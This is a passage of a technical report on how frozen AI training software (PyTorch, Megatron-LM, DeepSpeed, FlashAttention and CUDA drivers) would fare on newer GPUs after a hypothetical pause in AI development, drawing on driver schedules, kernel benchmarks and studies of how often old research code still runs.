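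Translated code can also behave differently. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and before the Volta generation the threads in a group ran in lockstep. Since Volta they can advance separately, so code that relied on lockstep may execute differently. NVIDIA offers a compiler option that restores the older scheduling, but using it requires recompiling the code. A future GPU generation could bring a similar change.

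### How old chips lose support

In CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA removed compilation and library support for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, along with all other chips below compute capability 7.5. Developers can still compile for these chips with a 12.x toolkit, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2*. Programs already compiled keep running as long as the driver supports the chip. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* lists driver 580 as the last for these generations, with support until mid-2028.

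When one library drops support for a chip, libraries that depend on it can end up doing the same. PyTorch's developers dropped Volta from their CUDA 12.8 packages in version 2.11 because they wanted to update cuDNN, whose newer versions no longer supported Volta (*Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*). They had restored Volta to those packages in version 2.8, when they removed Maxwell and Pascal. They made that earlier change to follow NVIDIA's hardware support more closely and to limit the size of the packages (*CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*). Each additional chip needs its own cubins, so supporting old hardware makes the download larger for everyone.

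PyTorch's developers then removed the CUDA 12.8 packages altogether, which they had scheduled for April 2026 in *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. This left only the CUDA 12.6 packages for Volta and older chips. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announces the end of these too, starting with version 2.15. The table shows which chips the developers' x86 packages support.

| Chip generation | 2.11 with CUDA 12.6 | 2.11 with CUDA 12.8 | 2.11 with CUDA 13.0 | 2.15 with CUDA 13.x |
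|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell (5.0), Pascal (6.0), Volta (7.0) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turing (7.5), Ampere (8.0, 8.6), Hopper (9.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell (10.0, 12.0) | No | Yes | Yes, with PTX for 12.0 on Linux | Yes |

The PyTorch version alone therefore doesn't determine which chips a package can use. Someone who preserved "PyTorch 2.11" without recording the CUDA build might have a package that works on Volta but not Blackwell, or the reverse.

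Older cards lose support gradually. PyTorch 2.14 remains available to download, and owners of these cards can compile later versions with a 12.x toolkit. PyTorch's developers also keep one CUDA 12.6 build in their automatic tests to catch changes that break it. This works only if people keep running the tests and fixing the failures.

Volta's history gives a rough idea of what might happen to the H100. NVIDIA introduced Volta in 2017 and removed it from the toolkit eight years later, in 2025. PyTorch's last ready-made packages for Volta came after nine years, and driver support should end after eleven. The H100 came out in 2022, so at the same intervals it would leave the toolkit in 2030, get its last PyTorch packages in 2031 and lose driver support in 2033. NVIDIA has announced no such schedule. If an agreement froze chip designs, the company would have little reason to drop the H100 while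 factories were still making it.

### One H100 release in four situations

Suppose a team freezes a working release for the H100 and tries to run it several years later. The result depends on both the driver and the chip:

| | H100 | Chip of a later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver from the time of the freeze | Runs | Does not run until the operator installs a newer driver |
| Driver from after the pause | Runs, if the driver still supports the H100 | Runs if all its libraries include ordinary PTX; otherwise needs a rebuild |

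An H100 runs the stored cubins unchanged under either driver. Under the MIRI draft, a team could keep using H100s for as long as it could get replacements.

The driver has to support the chip, so rebuilding the framework is not enough to run it on a new chip with an old driver. NVIDIA says every CUDA program on Blackwell needs driver 570 or newer. Similarly, Wilson reported in *NVIDIA Hopper H100 PCIe GPUs Now Supported In R520 Linux driver* that support for the PCIe version of the H100 arrived with Linux driver 520.61.05. The forward-compatibility package wouldn't add support for a new chip, because it leaves the driver's hardware module unchanged.

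If chip development continues, the likely combination is a new driver on a new chip, and users have already documented what happens when the PTX is missing. In *PyTorch support for sm_120*, the owner of an RTX 5060, a Blackwell card with compute capability 12.0, tried PyTorch 2.5.1 with CUDA 12.1, both of which predated Blackwell. PyTorch reported that CUDA was available, but creating a single random number on the GPU failed because there was no kernel image for the card. Another participant recommended any package with CUDA 12.8, and a nightly build with that version worked.

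The H100 had the same problem when it was new. On a mailing list at Massachusetts General Hospital, a user named Amir reported that the brain-imaging tool NextBrain could not use an H100. NextBrain's copy of PyTorch supported only compute capabilities 3.7 to 8.6. Amir had first raised the issue a few months earlier. Another tool had the same fault until its maintainers updated its PyTorch dependency.

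In both cases the solution was a newer PyTorch package that supported the chip. Such a package would probably also exist after a pause, because inference companies would need it. But the frozen framework might not work with the new PyTorch, and then the team would also have to repair the framework's code. Amir's report shows how long even a simple dependency update can take when users have to wait for a tool's maintainers.

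### What forces an operator to change the driver

NVIDIA releases drivers in three kinds of branch. New-feature branches receive no updates after release. Production branches appear about twice a year and have one year of support. Long-term branches appear about every 18 months and have three. In October 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gave the following dates:

| Driver branch | Kind | End of support |
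|---|---|---|
| 535 | Long-term | June 2026 |
| 580 | Long-term | June 2028 |
| 595 | Production | March 2027 |
| 610 | New-feature | August 2026 |

Support for any of these branches would end during a five-year pause. Over ten years, an operator who started on a newly released long-term branch and always moved to another long-term branch would have to switch at least three times to stay supported.

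An unsupported driver keeps working but no longer receives security fixes. The lack of fixes is a strong reason to update a server that handles customers' data, but it matters less for an isolated cluster used only to preserve old software.

New hardware can force a driver change sooner. All the NVIDIA GPUs in one server normally share a driver, so an operator who replaces a broken card with a newer model needs a driver that supports both. Sometimes no such driver exists. A Volta card, for example, needs driver 580 or older, so it cannot share a server with a chip that needs a later one.

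Operating-system updates can have the same effect, because the driver's hardware module runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The notes to CUDA 13.2 Update 2 describe a fault that stops CUDA from starting on certain Linux kernels when a security feature that randomises memory locations is on. NVIDIA's preferred workaround is to turn that feature off until the Linux developers fix the fault. An operator could therefore be unable to use the GPUs after a routine system update, without changing any NVIDIA software.

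Bug fixes are a weaker reason to update the driver, because some of them don't reach old programs. The same CUDA release fixed a compiler bug, present since CUDA 12.8, that could produce wrong results in kernels with nested branches. A new driver doesn't correct cubins compiled with the faulty toolkit, because the chip runs them exactly as stored, so developers have to recompile them. Updates can also introduce bugs. The previous CUDA release added a cuBLAS bug that gave wrong results for some multiplications in a four-bit number format on Blackwell.

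An international agreement could also require driver updates outside NVIDIA's schedule. If inspectors required monitoring functions in the driver, every operator in a monitored facility would have to install a version that contained them. NVIDIA could limit the disruption by adding those functions to an existing long-term branch, so that operators of older chips would not have to install a driver that no longer supported them.

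## Speed and number formats on new accelerator generations

When a driver translates old PTX for a new chip, the kernel still runs its operations in the order its developers planned for the old chip. It doesn't use the matrix instructions and data paths that NVIDIA added later. In the best-documented case, this halved a kernel's utilisation in one generation. A whole training step loses less, and the new chip may still finish it sooner than the old one.

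### Attention kernels on three chips

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the GPU computes scores against the other tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. Softmax needs one exponential per score. A plain implementation writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a family of public kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022, processes the table in small tiles that stay on the chip.

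Developers have rewritten FlashAttention for successive NVIDIA generations, so its published speeds show how much slower old code runs on new GPUs than code written for them. The table gives the best 16-bit results in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Kernel | Chip | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | H100 | 335 | About 35% |
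| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 (Blackwell) | Does not run | – |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

In *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), the same code ran 46% faster on the H100 than on the A100. The H100's peak rate is about three times the A100's, so utilisation fell by about half. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the kernel for the H100 and more than doubled its speed on that chip. The paper appeared about two years after the H100.

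FlashAttention-3 cannot run on Blackwell because it uses Hopper's wgmma instruction. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new kernel for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Six months later, the kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat version 4 by 7.3% on average. The gain was smaller for causal attention, which most language models need and in which each token uses only earlier tokens. In that case, the newer kernel was 8% faster in the backward pass, which computes gradients, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

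### Why the old kernels fall behind

A GPU consists of many identical processors, 132 in an H100 and 148 in a B200. Each has its own tensor cores, a small shared memory, and registers, which hold the values that individual threads are working on. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, describe how NVIDIA changed the matrix instructions in each generation:

| Generation | Matrix operations per processor per clock cycle (16-bit) | Threads needed for one instruction | Where the result goes | Main new number formats |
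|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 1,024 | 8 | Registers | FP16 |
| Ampere | 2,048 | 32 | Registers | BF16 |
| Hopper | 4,096 | 128 | Registers | 8-bit (FP8) |
| Blackwell | 8,192 | 1 | Separate "tensor memory" | 8-, 6- and 4-bit with block scaling |

Threads also do less of the work of moving data on newer chips. On Volta, data from main memory had to pass through registers to reach shared memory. Ampere chips can copy it there directly while the threads do other work. On Hopper, a single thread can start a large copy that a dedicated unit carries out, and the tensor cores can also multiply matrices while the threads do other work.

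A kernel written for the A100 makes little use of this. It tends to start a multiplication, wait for the result and then compute the softmax while the tensor cores sit idle. Shah and colleagues redesigned the kernel so that some groups of threads only fetch data, while two other groups alternate, one computing its softmax while the tensor cores multiply for the other. In one test, the alternation alone raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. A driver does not redesign a kernel this way when it translates PTX.

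From Hopper to Blackwell, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the tensor cores but not of the unit that computes exponentials. For a typical tile of 128 by 128 attention scores, the multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles on Hopper and 1,024 on Blackwell, while the exponentials take 1,024 on both. A kernel that did one after the other would need 3,072 cycles on Hopper and 2,048 on Blackwell, so it would run only 1.5 times as fast at the same clock speed.

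Zadouri and colleagues worked around this by computing 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units. The best percentage depends on the chip. The B200 and the later B300 are both Blackwell chips, but the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, so a kernel tuned for the B200 may need retuning for the B300. *MpFA* (2026) reports that attention kernels written for desktop Blackwell chips cannot fully exploit the data-centre ones.

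In the backward pass, which contains five of attention's seven matrix multiplications, the bottleneck is instead shared memory. On the B200, reading and writing shared memory for one tile takes 3,328 cycles, while the multiplications take 2,560. Zadouri and colleagues reduced the memory time to 2,688 cycles by making pairs of processors share their inputs. Inference doesn't need the backward pass, so during a pause engineers might tune only the forward pass for new chips.

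A frozen framework release that calls cuDNN for attention could still get faster kernels through a library update, provided the new library worked with the rest of the release. NVIDIA has added many of version 4's techniques to cuDNN, and newer cuDNN versions are about as fast as version 4.

### How much longer a run takes

Suppose a part of the training step takes a share *a* of the time in a well-tuned run, and old code makes that part *s* times slower. The whole step then takes

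slowdown = (1 − a) + a × s

times as long. If attention takes 20% of the time and runs 2.1 times slower, roughly the gap between versions 2 and 3 on the H100, the slowdown is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 1.22.

A team can respond to this slowdown by training for longer, using more chips or shrinking the run. In the earlier example, 1,024 H100s took 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With a slowdown of 1.22, they would need about 35 days. Finishing in 29 days would take about 1,250 GPUs, but with tensor- and pipeline-parallel sizes of 8 each, the team could add GPUs only in groups of 64, so it would probably use 1,280. With neither more time nor more chips, it could do only 82% of the planned training.

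Attention's share of the training time matters as much as how much attention slows down. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts attention at 10 to 15% of the operations for short texts and 69% for texts of 64,000 tokens. The table uses such figures as rough estimates of the share of time, although the two aren't exactly the same.

| What runs slowly | a | s | Slowdown | Length of the 29-day run |
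|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, moderate texts | 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.22 | 35 days |
| Attention, 64,000-token texts | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.76 | 51 days |
| Matrix multiplications outside attention | 0.70 | 2.1 | 1.77 | 51 days |
| Attention with no tiled kernel | 0.20 | 16 | 4.00 | 116 days |

The third row is based on NVIDIA's measurement that matrix multiplications take about 70% of training time for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. This case is probably the least likely of the four, because cuBLAS performs most of these multiplications and NVIDIA would keep tuning it for inference.

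The last row shows the worst case, in which no FlashAttention version runs on the new chip. A framework might then fall back on plain attention, which Shah and colleagues found to be 3 to 16 times slower than FlashAttention-3. Plain attention also needs far more memory. For a text of 65,536 tokens, one table of attention scores in 16-bit numbers takes 8.6 gigabytes, and a model has many such tables in every layer. Long texts might therefore not fit in memory until a person or an AI agent wrote a new kernel.

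### Why 16-bit recipes don't convert to 8 or 4 bits

Many training recipes use BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the software doesn't need to rescale very large or very small values to make them fit. The H100 multiplies FP8 numbers twice as fast as BF16, and Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers faster still.

In current versions of Megatron-LM, a user can turn on 8-bit training with a few options because NVIDIA's engineers have already written the kernels and tested the method. A release that predates a number format has no such options, so someone must first decide how to scale the numbers, which layers to leave in higher precision and how to limit rounding errors, and then write fast kernels to implement this.

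Scaling is the main difficulty. NVIDIA's 4-bit numbers can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To store a matrix in this format, the software divides its entries by a scale factor so that the largest becomes 6. If one entry is 600 and most are near 1, the factor is 100, and all the ordinary entries round to zero. Giving each small block of entries its own factor confines the damage to the block that contains the outlier. NVIDIA recommends different blocks for different chips:

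| Method | Chip | Values that share a scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Blockwise FP8 | Hopper | 128 in a row for activations and gradients; 128 × 128 for weights |
| MXFP8 | Blackwell | 32 in a row |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | Blackwell | 16 in a row, or 16 × 16 for weights, plus one factor for the whole matrix |

These blocks must run along the dimension that the matrix multiplication sums over. The forward pass multiplies by a weight matrix and the backward pass by its transpose, so each pass needs blocks that run in a different direction. With MXFP8, NVIDIA therefore stores a second copy of weights and activations, scaled in the other direction. Sending both 8-bit copies between GPUs would take as much bandwidth as sending one 16-bit copy, so Megatron Core sends parameters in 16 bits.

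In attention, each of six matrices is used in two products that sum over different dimensions. Making a separate scaled copy of each matrix for each product can take a substantial fraction of attention's training time, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents a kernel that avoids this. The kernel uses one scale factor for every 32 consecutive tokens across the full width of an attention head, so the same scaled copy works for both products. Most current recipes leave attention in 16 bits.

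NVIDIA added two more techniques for 4-bit training. One mixes neighbouring values before rounding, which spreads out any outlier. The other rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, because ordinary rounding causes a bias that harms training. Running these steps in separate kernels would lose much of the time 4-bit training saves, so NVIDIA combined them with the conversion to 4 bits.

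Even careful scaling leaves much larger errors than 16-bit arithmetic. Shah and colleagues tested attention on artificial data with occasional outliers. Their 8-bit kernel had an average error of 0.0091, compared with 0.024 for a simpler 8-bit method and 0.00019 for the 16-bit kernel. They left the effect on large-scale training to later work. The only convincing test of an 8-bit method is to train a large model with it and check that the model learns as well as it should. Blockwise FP8 has a good reputation because developers used it for models such as DeepSeek-V3. Under a training cap, a team could design a method for a new format but might not be allowed to test it at the necessary scale.

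The team could keep training in 16 bits. On its GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips, NVIDIA measured DeepSeek-V3 training at 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU with MXFP8 and 857 with BF16, so the 16-bit run would take about 22% longer. The slowdown is much smaller than the difference in peak rates because a training step includes a lot of work that 8-bit multiplication doesn't speed up. The 16-bit run would also need about 16 gigabytes more memory per GPU for this model's activations, so the team might have to split the model differently.

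Avoiding 4-bit attention may sacrifice less speed than the chip's specifications suggest. *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that the time spent computing exponentials offset the fourfold speed advantage of 4-bit tensor cores on the B200. Attention ran faster only when the first of its two multiplications used low-precision block scaling and the second stayed in 8 or 16 bits.

NVIDIA could also stop improving an old format. Patel and Chen point out that the company dropped 4-bit integers from Hopper's main matrix instruction and reduced the speed of 8-bit integers in later Blackwell chips. But BF16 speed per processor has so far doubled in each generation since Ampere.

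### Faster links and new layouts

NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections join eight GPUs in most H100 servers and 72 in the NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips. Bandwidth between separate NVLink groups is about ten times lower than within them.

The difference matters most for models with many expert sub-networks. Each token goes to a few experts, which may be on other GPUs, and the results have to come back. When DeepSeek-V3's experts span several servers, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. NVIDIA advises users to keep the product of the tensor-parallel and expert-parallel sizes no larger than the number of GPUs that NVLink connects.

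For a model with 256 experts per layer, a layout designed for H100 servers might spread the experts over eight GPUs, with 32 on each. For an NVL72, NVIDIA suggests using 64 GPUs, with four experts on each. The old layout would still run on the new rack, but it would use more memory per GPU, and the team might need extra pipeline stages to make the model fit, which would add idle time.

Engineers can usually change the layout in a frozen release, since the sizes are settings. Megatron Core can also load a checkpoint into a different layout from the one it was saved in, so a team could move a half-trained model to the new rack. Engineers can check whether a layout fits in memory by simulating the full set of GPUs on a single GPU. Finding a fast layout takes longer. There are too many combinations to test all of them, so NVIDIA describes its own settings as the best it found by trial.

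Changing settings can't make up for missing communication code. NVIDIA used the DeepEP library to exchange tokens on H100s, but HybridEP on GB200 and GB300 racks. A release from before HybridEP could use the larger group of GPUs, but probably not the group's full bandwidth.

An agreement could also push layouts the other way. If inspectors limited the bandwidth between chips, as the MIRI draft would allow, a team would want smaller tensor- and expert-parallel groups and more pipeline stages, because pipeline parallelism needs less communication.

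### AMD and Google chips

Cubins and PTX run only on NVIDIA chips, so a team moving to AMD would have to rebuild from source with ROCm. PyTorch's AMD version handles much of the difference, but any kernels the framework's developers wrote for NVIDIA hardware still need AMD versions.

AMD has done this work for some releases, but only for specific combinations of hardware and software. AMD's *Stanford Megatron-LM compatibility* (2026) covers a variant of Megatron-LM from Stanford University. AMD maintains its own copy of this variant and has validated it on one chip, the MI300X. The page, dated 8 January 2026, lists supported features for ROCm 6.3.0, although AMD's January container for the main Megatron-LM already used ROCm 7.1.0. The supported models are BERT, GPT, T5 and ICT, all older designs. The features include mixture-of-experts training and a sharded optimizer, but not 8-bit training.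 A team with exactly this combination could start from AMD's container for the Stanford variant, but a team with a newer AMD chip or a different Megatron-LM release would have to do some of the porting itself.

The best number format can also depend on the vendor. Blackwell processes 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, but Patel and Chen report that AMD's CDNA 4 chips process 6-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit speed.

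Google's TPUs would require a larger change. They don't run CUDA or ROCm code, and programmers normally use them through XLA, a compiler that also plans much of the communication between chips. A team would probably do better to switch from the NVIDIA framework to one written for TPUs, such as Google's MaxText, and carry over the model's design, data and training settings.

### Does a faster chip make up for the loss?

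Lower utilisation on a new chip does no harm if the chip is fast enough to make up for it. FlashAttention-2 used only about a third of the H100's capacity but still ran 46% faster than on the A100.

In NVIDIA's tests, training in BF16, an older number format, was 2.3 times as fast on the GB200 as on the H100. Using 256 GPUs, Megatron Core trained Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, at 320 TFLOP/s per GPU on the H100 and 750 on the GB200. Switching to MXFP8 raised the GB200 figure to 919. A team that never adopted 8-bit training would therefore still get most of the benefit of the new hardware. But NVIDIA had adapted the rest of the software to the GB200, so these results are weak evidence of how old kernels would perform.

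Attention could gain much less. Zadouri and colleagues found version 4 to be 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast in the forward pass as a kernel in Triton, a simpler language for GPU programming. The Triton kernel therefore ran at very roughly 600 to 760 TFLOP/s on the B200, about the same as version 3 on an H100. It used instructions specific to the B200, so code written before that chip might be slower. Stashuk and colleagues later beat version 4 with a kernel written in an extended version of Triton, so the language wasn't the main problem.

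Suppose attention gets no faster on the B200 while everything else speeds up by 2.25 times, the ratio of the chips' peak rates. If attention took 20% of the step on the H100, the new step takes 0.8/2.25 + 0.2 = 0.56 of the old time, so training is 1.8 times as fast. If attention took 69%, training is only 1.2 times as fast. Both estimates are optimistic about the other kernels, but they suggest that a team would usually gain from moving to the new chip, even with poor attention code.

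An old kernel might run faster on a new chip without doing more training per unit of electricity. A B200 can draw 1,000 watts and an H100 700, so if the kernel runs only 1.2 times as fast on the B200 but draws 1.4 times the power, it uses more electricity for the same training. The speedup may also shrink over several generations, because an old kernel's speed increasingly depends on the parts of the chip that improve least. For example, the exponential unit did the same number of operations per clock cycle on the B200 as on the H100.

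## Rebuilding an old release from source

Suppose an engineer in 2031 has to run a 2026 release of Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed on a new cluster. If nobody kept a working container, or if the container has no code for the new chips, the engineer must rebuild the release from source. The work has five steps: fetching the source, installing the Python packages, matching PyTorch to a CUDA toolkit, compiling the extensions that Python programs call, and running the tests. Most documented failures at these steps have short fixes, but finding the cause can take hours or days.

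### Fetching the source and its packages

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed will probably survive on some public server, since many people have copies. Smaller projects disappear more often. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, checked the links to code and data in ten years of papers from ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. Only 36% of the links from 2015 still worked, compared with 82% from 2018 and 94% from 2024.

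Whether code remains available seems to depend on its host as well as its age. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked for the GitHub repositories named in biomedical papers and found only 122 of about 5,360 missing. But all 49 repositories they had found missing two years earlier were still missing. For machine-learning papers, *Position* (2026) reports far more failures. In its counts for three sets of conference papers, 8,464 of 30,085 attempts to copy repositories failed, or 28%. Some of those repositories may never have been public.

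A large build can fail because one small project is missing. PyTorch's source code refers to other projects by address and version, and the build instructions include downloading them all. A compile command in *Building from source*, a PyTorch forum thread, mentions about a dozen of them, including CUTLASS. If the owner of one has deleted it, the engineer has to find a copy elsewhere.

The engineer installs the Python packages next. Megatron-core's open-ended requirements would bring in the newest versions available in 2031, so the engineer should specify the original versions instead. Those may no longer be available to download, which is a particular risk for torchtitan. If PyTorch's developers have deleted the nightly build that a torchtitan release needs, the engineer has to compile the same version from source.

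A complete list of requirements doesn't guarantee a successful installation. Samuel and Mietchen tried to install the declared dependencies of 15,817 notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) and failed for 5,429 of them. They found no mistakes in the lists and suspected that the failures came from the dependencies' own dependencies, which such lists often omit.

A program can still run when a package is missing. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, reran a political-science analysis written in R and got a warning that one library was not available for their version of R. The script finished, but some decimal digits differed from the original log, possibly because of the missing library.

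### Matching PyTorch to a toolkit and a chip

If the framework doesn't work with the newest PyTorch and the old release has no prebuilt package for the chip, the engineer could compile the old release with a newer toolkit. The usual advice is not to try this, because the old source may lack changes that the toolkit requires.

The user in *Cannot build PyTorch 2.3.1 with CUDA 12.9 on WSL2 (Ubuntu 22.04)* had little choice but to build the old release from source. A module in the project didn't work with the latest PyTorch, and the computer had an RTX 5080, a desktop Blackwell card newer than PyTorch 2.3.1. The build stopped because it could not find nvToolsExt, a library that lets programs label parts of their work for profiling tools. Training calculations don't need it. According to *NVTX not found / nvtxRangePushEx unresolved due to nvToolsExt → NVTX v3 transition*, a report about an unrelated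 scientific program, NVIDIA removed the library in CUDA 12.9 and replaced it with a newer version in a different form.

Windows users had met the same problem earlier, because NVIDIA's installer for CUDA 12 did not include the library. In the thread *Failed to find nvToolsExt*, they solved it by installing only that component from the CUDA 11.8 installer. In June 2024 an official fix was still waiting for review. A participant later posted a workaround, a few lines of build configuration that take minutes to apply.

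The toolkit has to be new enough for the chip and old enough for the source code. For PyTorch 2.3.1 on a Blackwell card under Linux, CUDA 12.8 is the first toolkit that can compile for the card, and 12.9 removes the old library that the source needs. Only 12.8 meets both conditions, and some other incompatibility might rule it out too. For a later chip, there may be no such version. The engineer would then have to edit the old source, or compile it with the old toolkit and include ordinary PTX for the driver to translate.

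A build can fail even with the right toolkit installed if it uses another one by mistake. In *Building from source*, the owner of an RTX 5090 had installed CUDA 12.9, which supports the card, but the build used an older copy of NVIDIA's compiler that was also on the machine. It failed at step 4,232 of 6,662 with the message "Unsupported gpu architecture 'compute_120'". Removing the older compiler solved the problem.

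Such late failures make each attempt time-consuming. The Arch Linux user skualos (2026) describes in *python-pytorch-cuda12.9 build error* spending several days trying to compile PyTorch. The first attempts froze the desktop until the user cut parallel jobs from 20 to 10, and a later one failed after several hours. A large server would compile faster, but an engineer would still find the errors one at a time.

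### Compiling the extensions

Older Megatron-LM releases get some of their fast kernels from Apex, NVIDIA's collection of PyTorch extensions. Apex's installation script stops if the installed CUDA toolkit is a different version from the one PyTorch was built with. Apex and PyTorch run in the same process and share CUDA libraries, so a mismatch could cause errors later. A minor version difference is sometimes harmless, and an engineer can delete the check and accept the risk.

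For one user with PyTorch 2.3.0, the script stopped before the comparison because it could not find a toolkit. It gave a Python error about adding a "NoneType" to a "str", which gives a newcomer little idea of what to install. The user had installed a package called cudatoolkit, but it probably contained the libraries without the compiler.

The same log contains signs of two other hazards for an old release. The script found no GPU on the machine, so it was set to compile for a default list of chips that ended with Ampere. An engineer who built this version on a server without GPUs could get an extension with no code for an H100, and would find out only when the first kernel launched. The log also contains a recommendation to pass build options to pip, Python's package installer, in a newer way than Apex's command did. A later version of pip may not accept the old command.

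With DeepSpeed, the same kinds of error can appear after the job has started, unless the engineer compiles the extensions beforehand.

### Running the tests

A rebuilt release that passes its tests can still differ from the original. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tested machine-learning repositories by making one small change at a time, such as using a different random seed or loosening a version requirement, and then running each repository's existing checks. The checks caught only 2 of 23 changes that affected the program. In most of the main sample, a check passed whenever the program finished without an error, whatever numbers it produced.

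The checks caught two changes, both loosened version requirements, the kind of change a rebuild is most likely to introduce. But the main sample had only three such cases, so this is little evidence that tests are good at detecting them. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed have many more tests than a typical research repository, but the engineer should still train a small model and compare its loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, with a log from the original release.

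### What usually causes the failure, and what fixes it

The cases above fit the pattern in Huang and colleagues' sample of 446 dependency faults. Incompatible software versions caused 70.0% of the faults, bugs in a dependency 11.9%, incomplete or misconfigured installations 8.3%, and unsuitable hardware only 2.9%. Developers introduced 90.8% of the faults while setting up the environment, but only 37.7% showed symptoms at that stage. More than half appeared later, while developers were writing their programs. An engineer who installs everything without errors may therefore still encounter most of the problems later.

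Developers changed the version of a dependency as part of the fix for 70.0% of the faults. They added a missing dependency for 11.9%, changed their own calls to a library for 9.6%, and rebuilt a dependency for 6.7%. Some faults needed several of these changes. An upgrade was involved in 188 fixes and a downgrade in 122. After a long pause, the engineer couldn't upgrade the frozen framework, because no newer release would exist. The engineer could still downgrade everything else, but only if the old packages had survived and supported the chip.

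These figures probably make repair look easier than it is. Huang and colleagues used only Stack Overflow posts with an accepted answer and closed GitHub issues, so they left out unsolved problems. In 114 cases, only the answers identified the dependency at fault, which suggests that the person asking had not known it. During a pause, there might be few people left to answer such questions.

### How often old code still runs

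Several research groups have run large samples of published code to measure how much of it still works. The samples were mostly small programs that scientists wrote for a single paper.

Trisovic and colleagues ran R scripts from the Harvard Dataverse, an archive for research data. The scripts dated from 2010 to 2020, nearly all from 2015 or later. They tried each one with three versions of R, first unchanged and then after a program had corrected common faults, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer. They allowed an hour per script and excluded those that timed out, about half of the total.

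Samuel and Mietchen's program installed each notebook's declared dependencies and ran the notebook without any manual repair. In the 2021 run, which Samuel and Mietchen (2022) reported under the same title, 396 of 4,169 notebooks (9.5%) finished without errors. In 2023, with a much larger collection, the share was 7.6%. The two collections differ too much for the drop to show how quickly notebooks decay. But between the runs, the researchers had to repair their own program, partly because of outdated functions and conflicting dependencies.

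Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours manually trying to run 100 packages from their conference sample. Shulepov's study covers 39 cases from machine-learning repositories. After the first attempt, he repaired environments but did not allow himself to change the source code. The table compares the four studies.

| Code | Sample | Ran as found | Ran after repair | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
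| R scripts, 2010–2020 | 3,830 files with a clear result | 25% | 40% | Missing or incompatible libraries; wrong file paths |
| Python notebooks from papers up to March 2023 | 15,817 notebooks | 7.6% | Not attempted | Missing modules |
| Software-engineering packages, 2015–2024 | 100 packages | 13% | 40% | Missing details of the required environment |
| Machine-learning repositories, various ages | 39 cases | 33% | 62% | Changes in environments and dependencies |

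Smaller studies found similar rates. In *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility* (2025), 18 of 38 experiments ran with at least one reproducibility tool. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. They estimated that replication succeeds 86% of the time when both code and data are available, and 33% of the time when only data are.

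For the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, ReScience, a journal for replications, invited scientists to run the original code, without rewriting it, from papers they had published before 2010. According to BSSw, a website about scientific software, 38 people took part, and one difficulty was getting programs off floppy disks. One participant reproduced a 2008 paper 12 years later and packaged the result so that a single command rebuilds it. Because participants volunteered and chose their own papers, the challenge can show that ten-year-old code sometimes runs, but not how often.

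Age only partly explains which packages failed. In Muttakin and colleagues' study, all four packages from 2015 and 2016 failed, but 8 of 11 from 2021 ran, compared with 7 of 22 from 2024. Documentation made a larger difference. Of the packages that specified their system, their dependencies and the dependency versions, 79% ran, compared with 8% of those that specified none of the three.

Many authors don't list their code's dependencies or say which versions it needs. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that only 37.6% of 380 repositories listed their dependencies and 21.6% gave any limits on versions. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) graded 83 repositories of tools for finding anomalies in computer logs, and missing or outdated dependency lists explained much of the difference between grades. The developers of LogLead, one of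 the better tools, kept maintaining it for research and teaching.

### Why small scripts are an imperfect guide

Many of the scripts failed for reasons that don't apply to Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed. Their authors had left out data files, used paths from their own computers or never tried the code on another machine, so some of the code would have failed on the day it was published. The frameworks' developers test each release on several machines, and many other people install it. The researchers also gave up sooner than would a team that needed to restart a training run. Muttakin and colleagues usually stopped after four hours on a problem if the documentation was poor.

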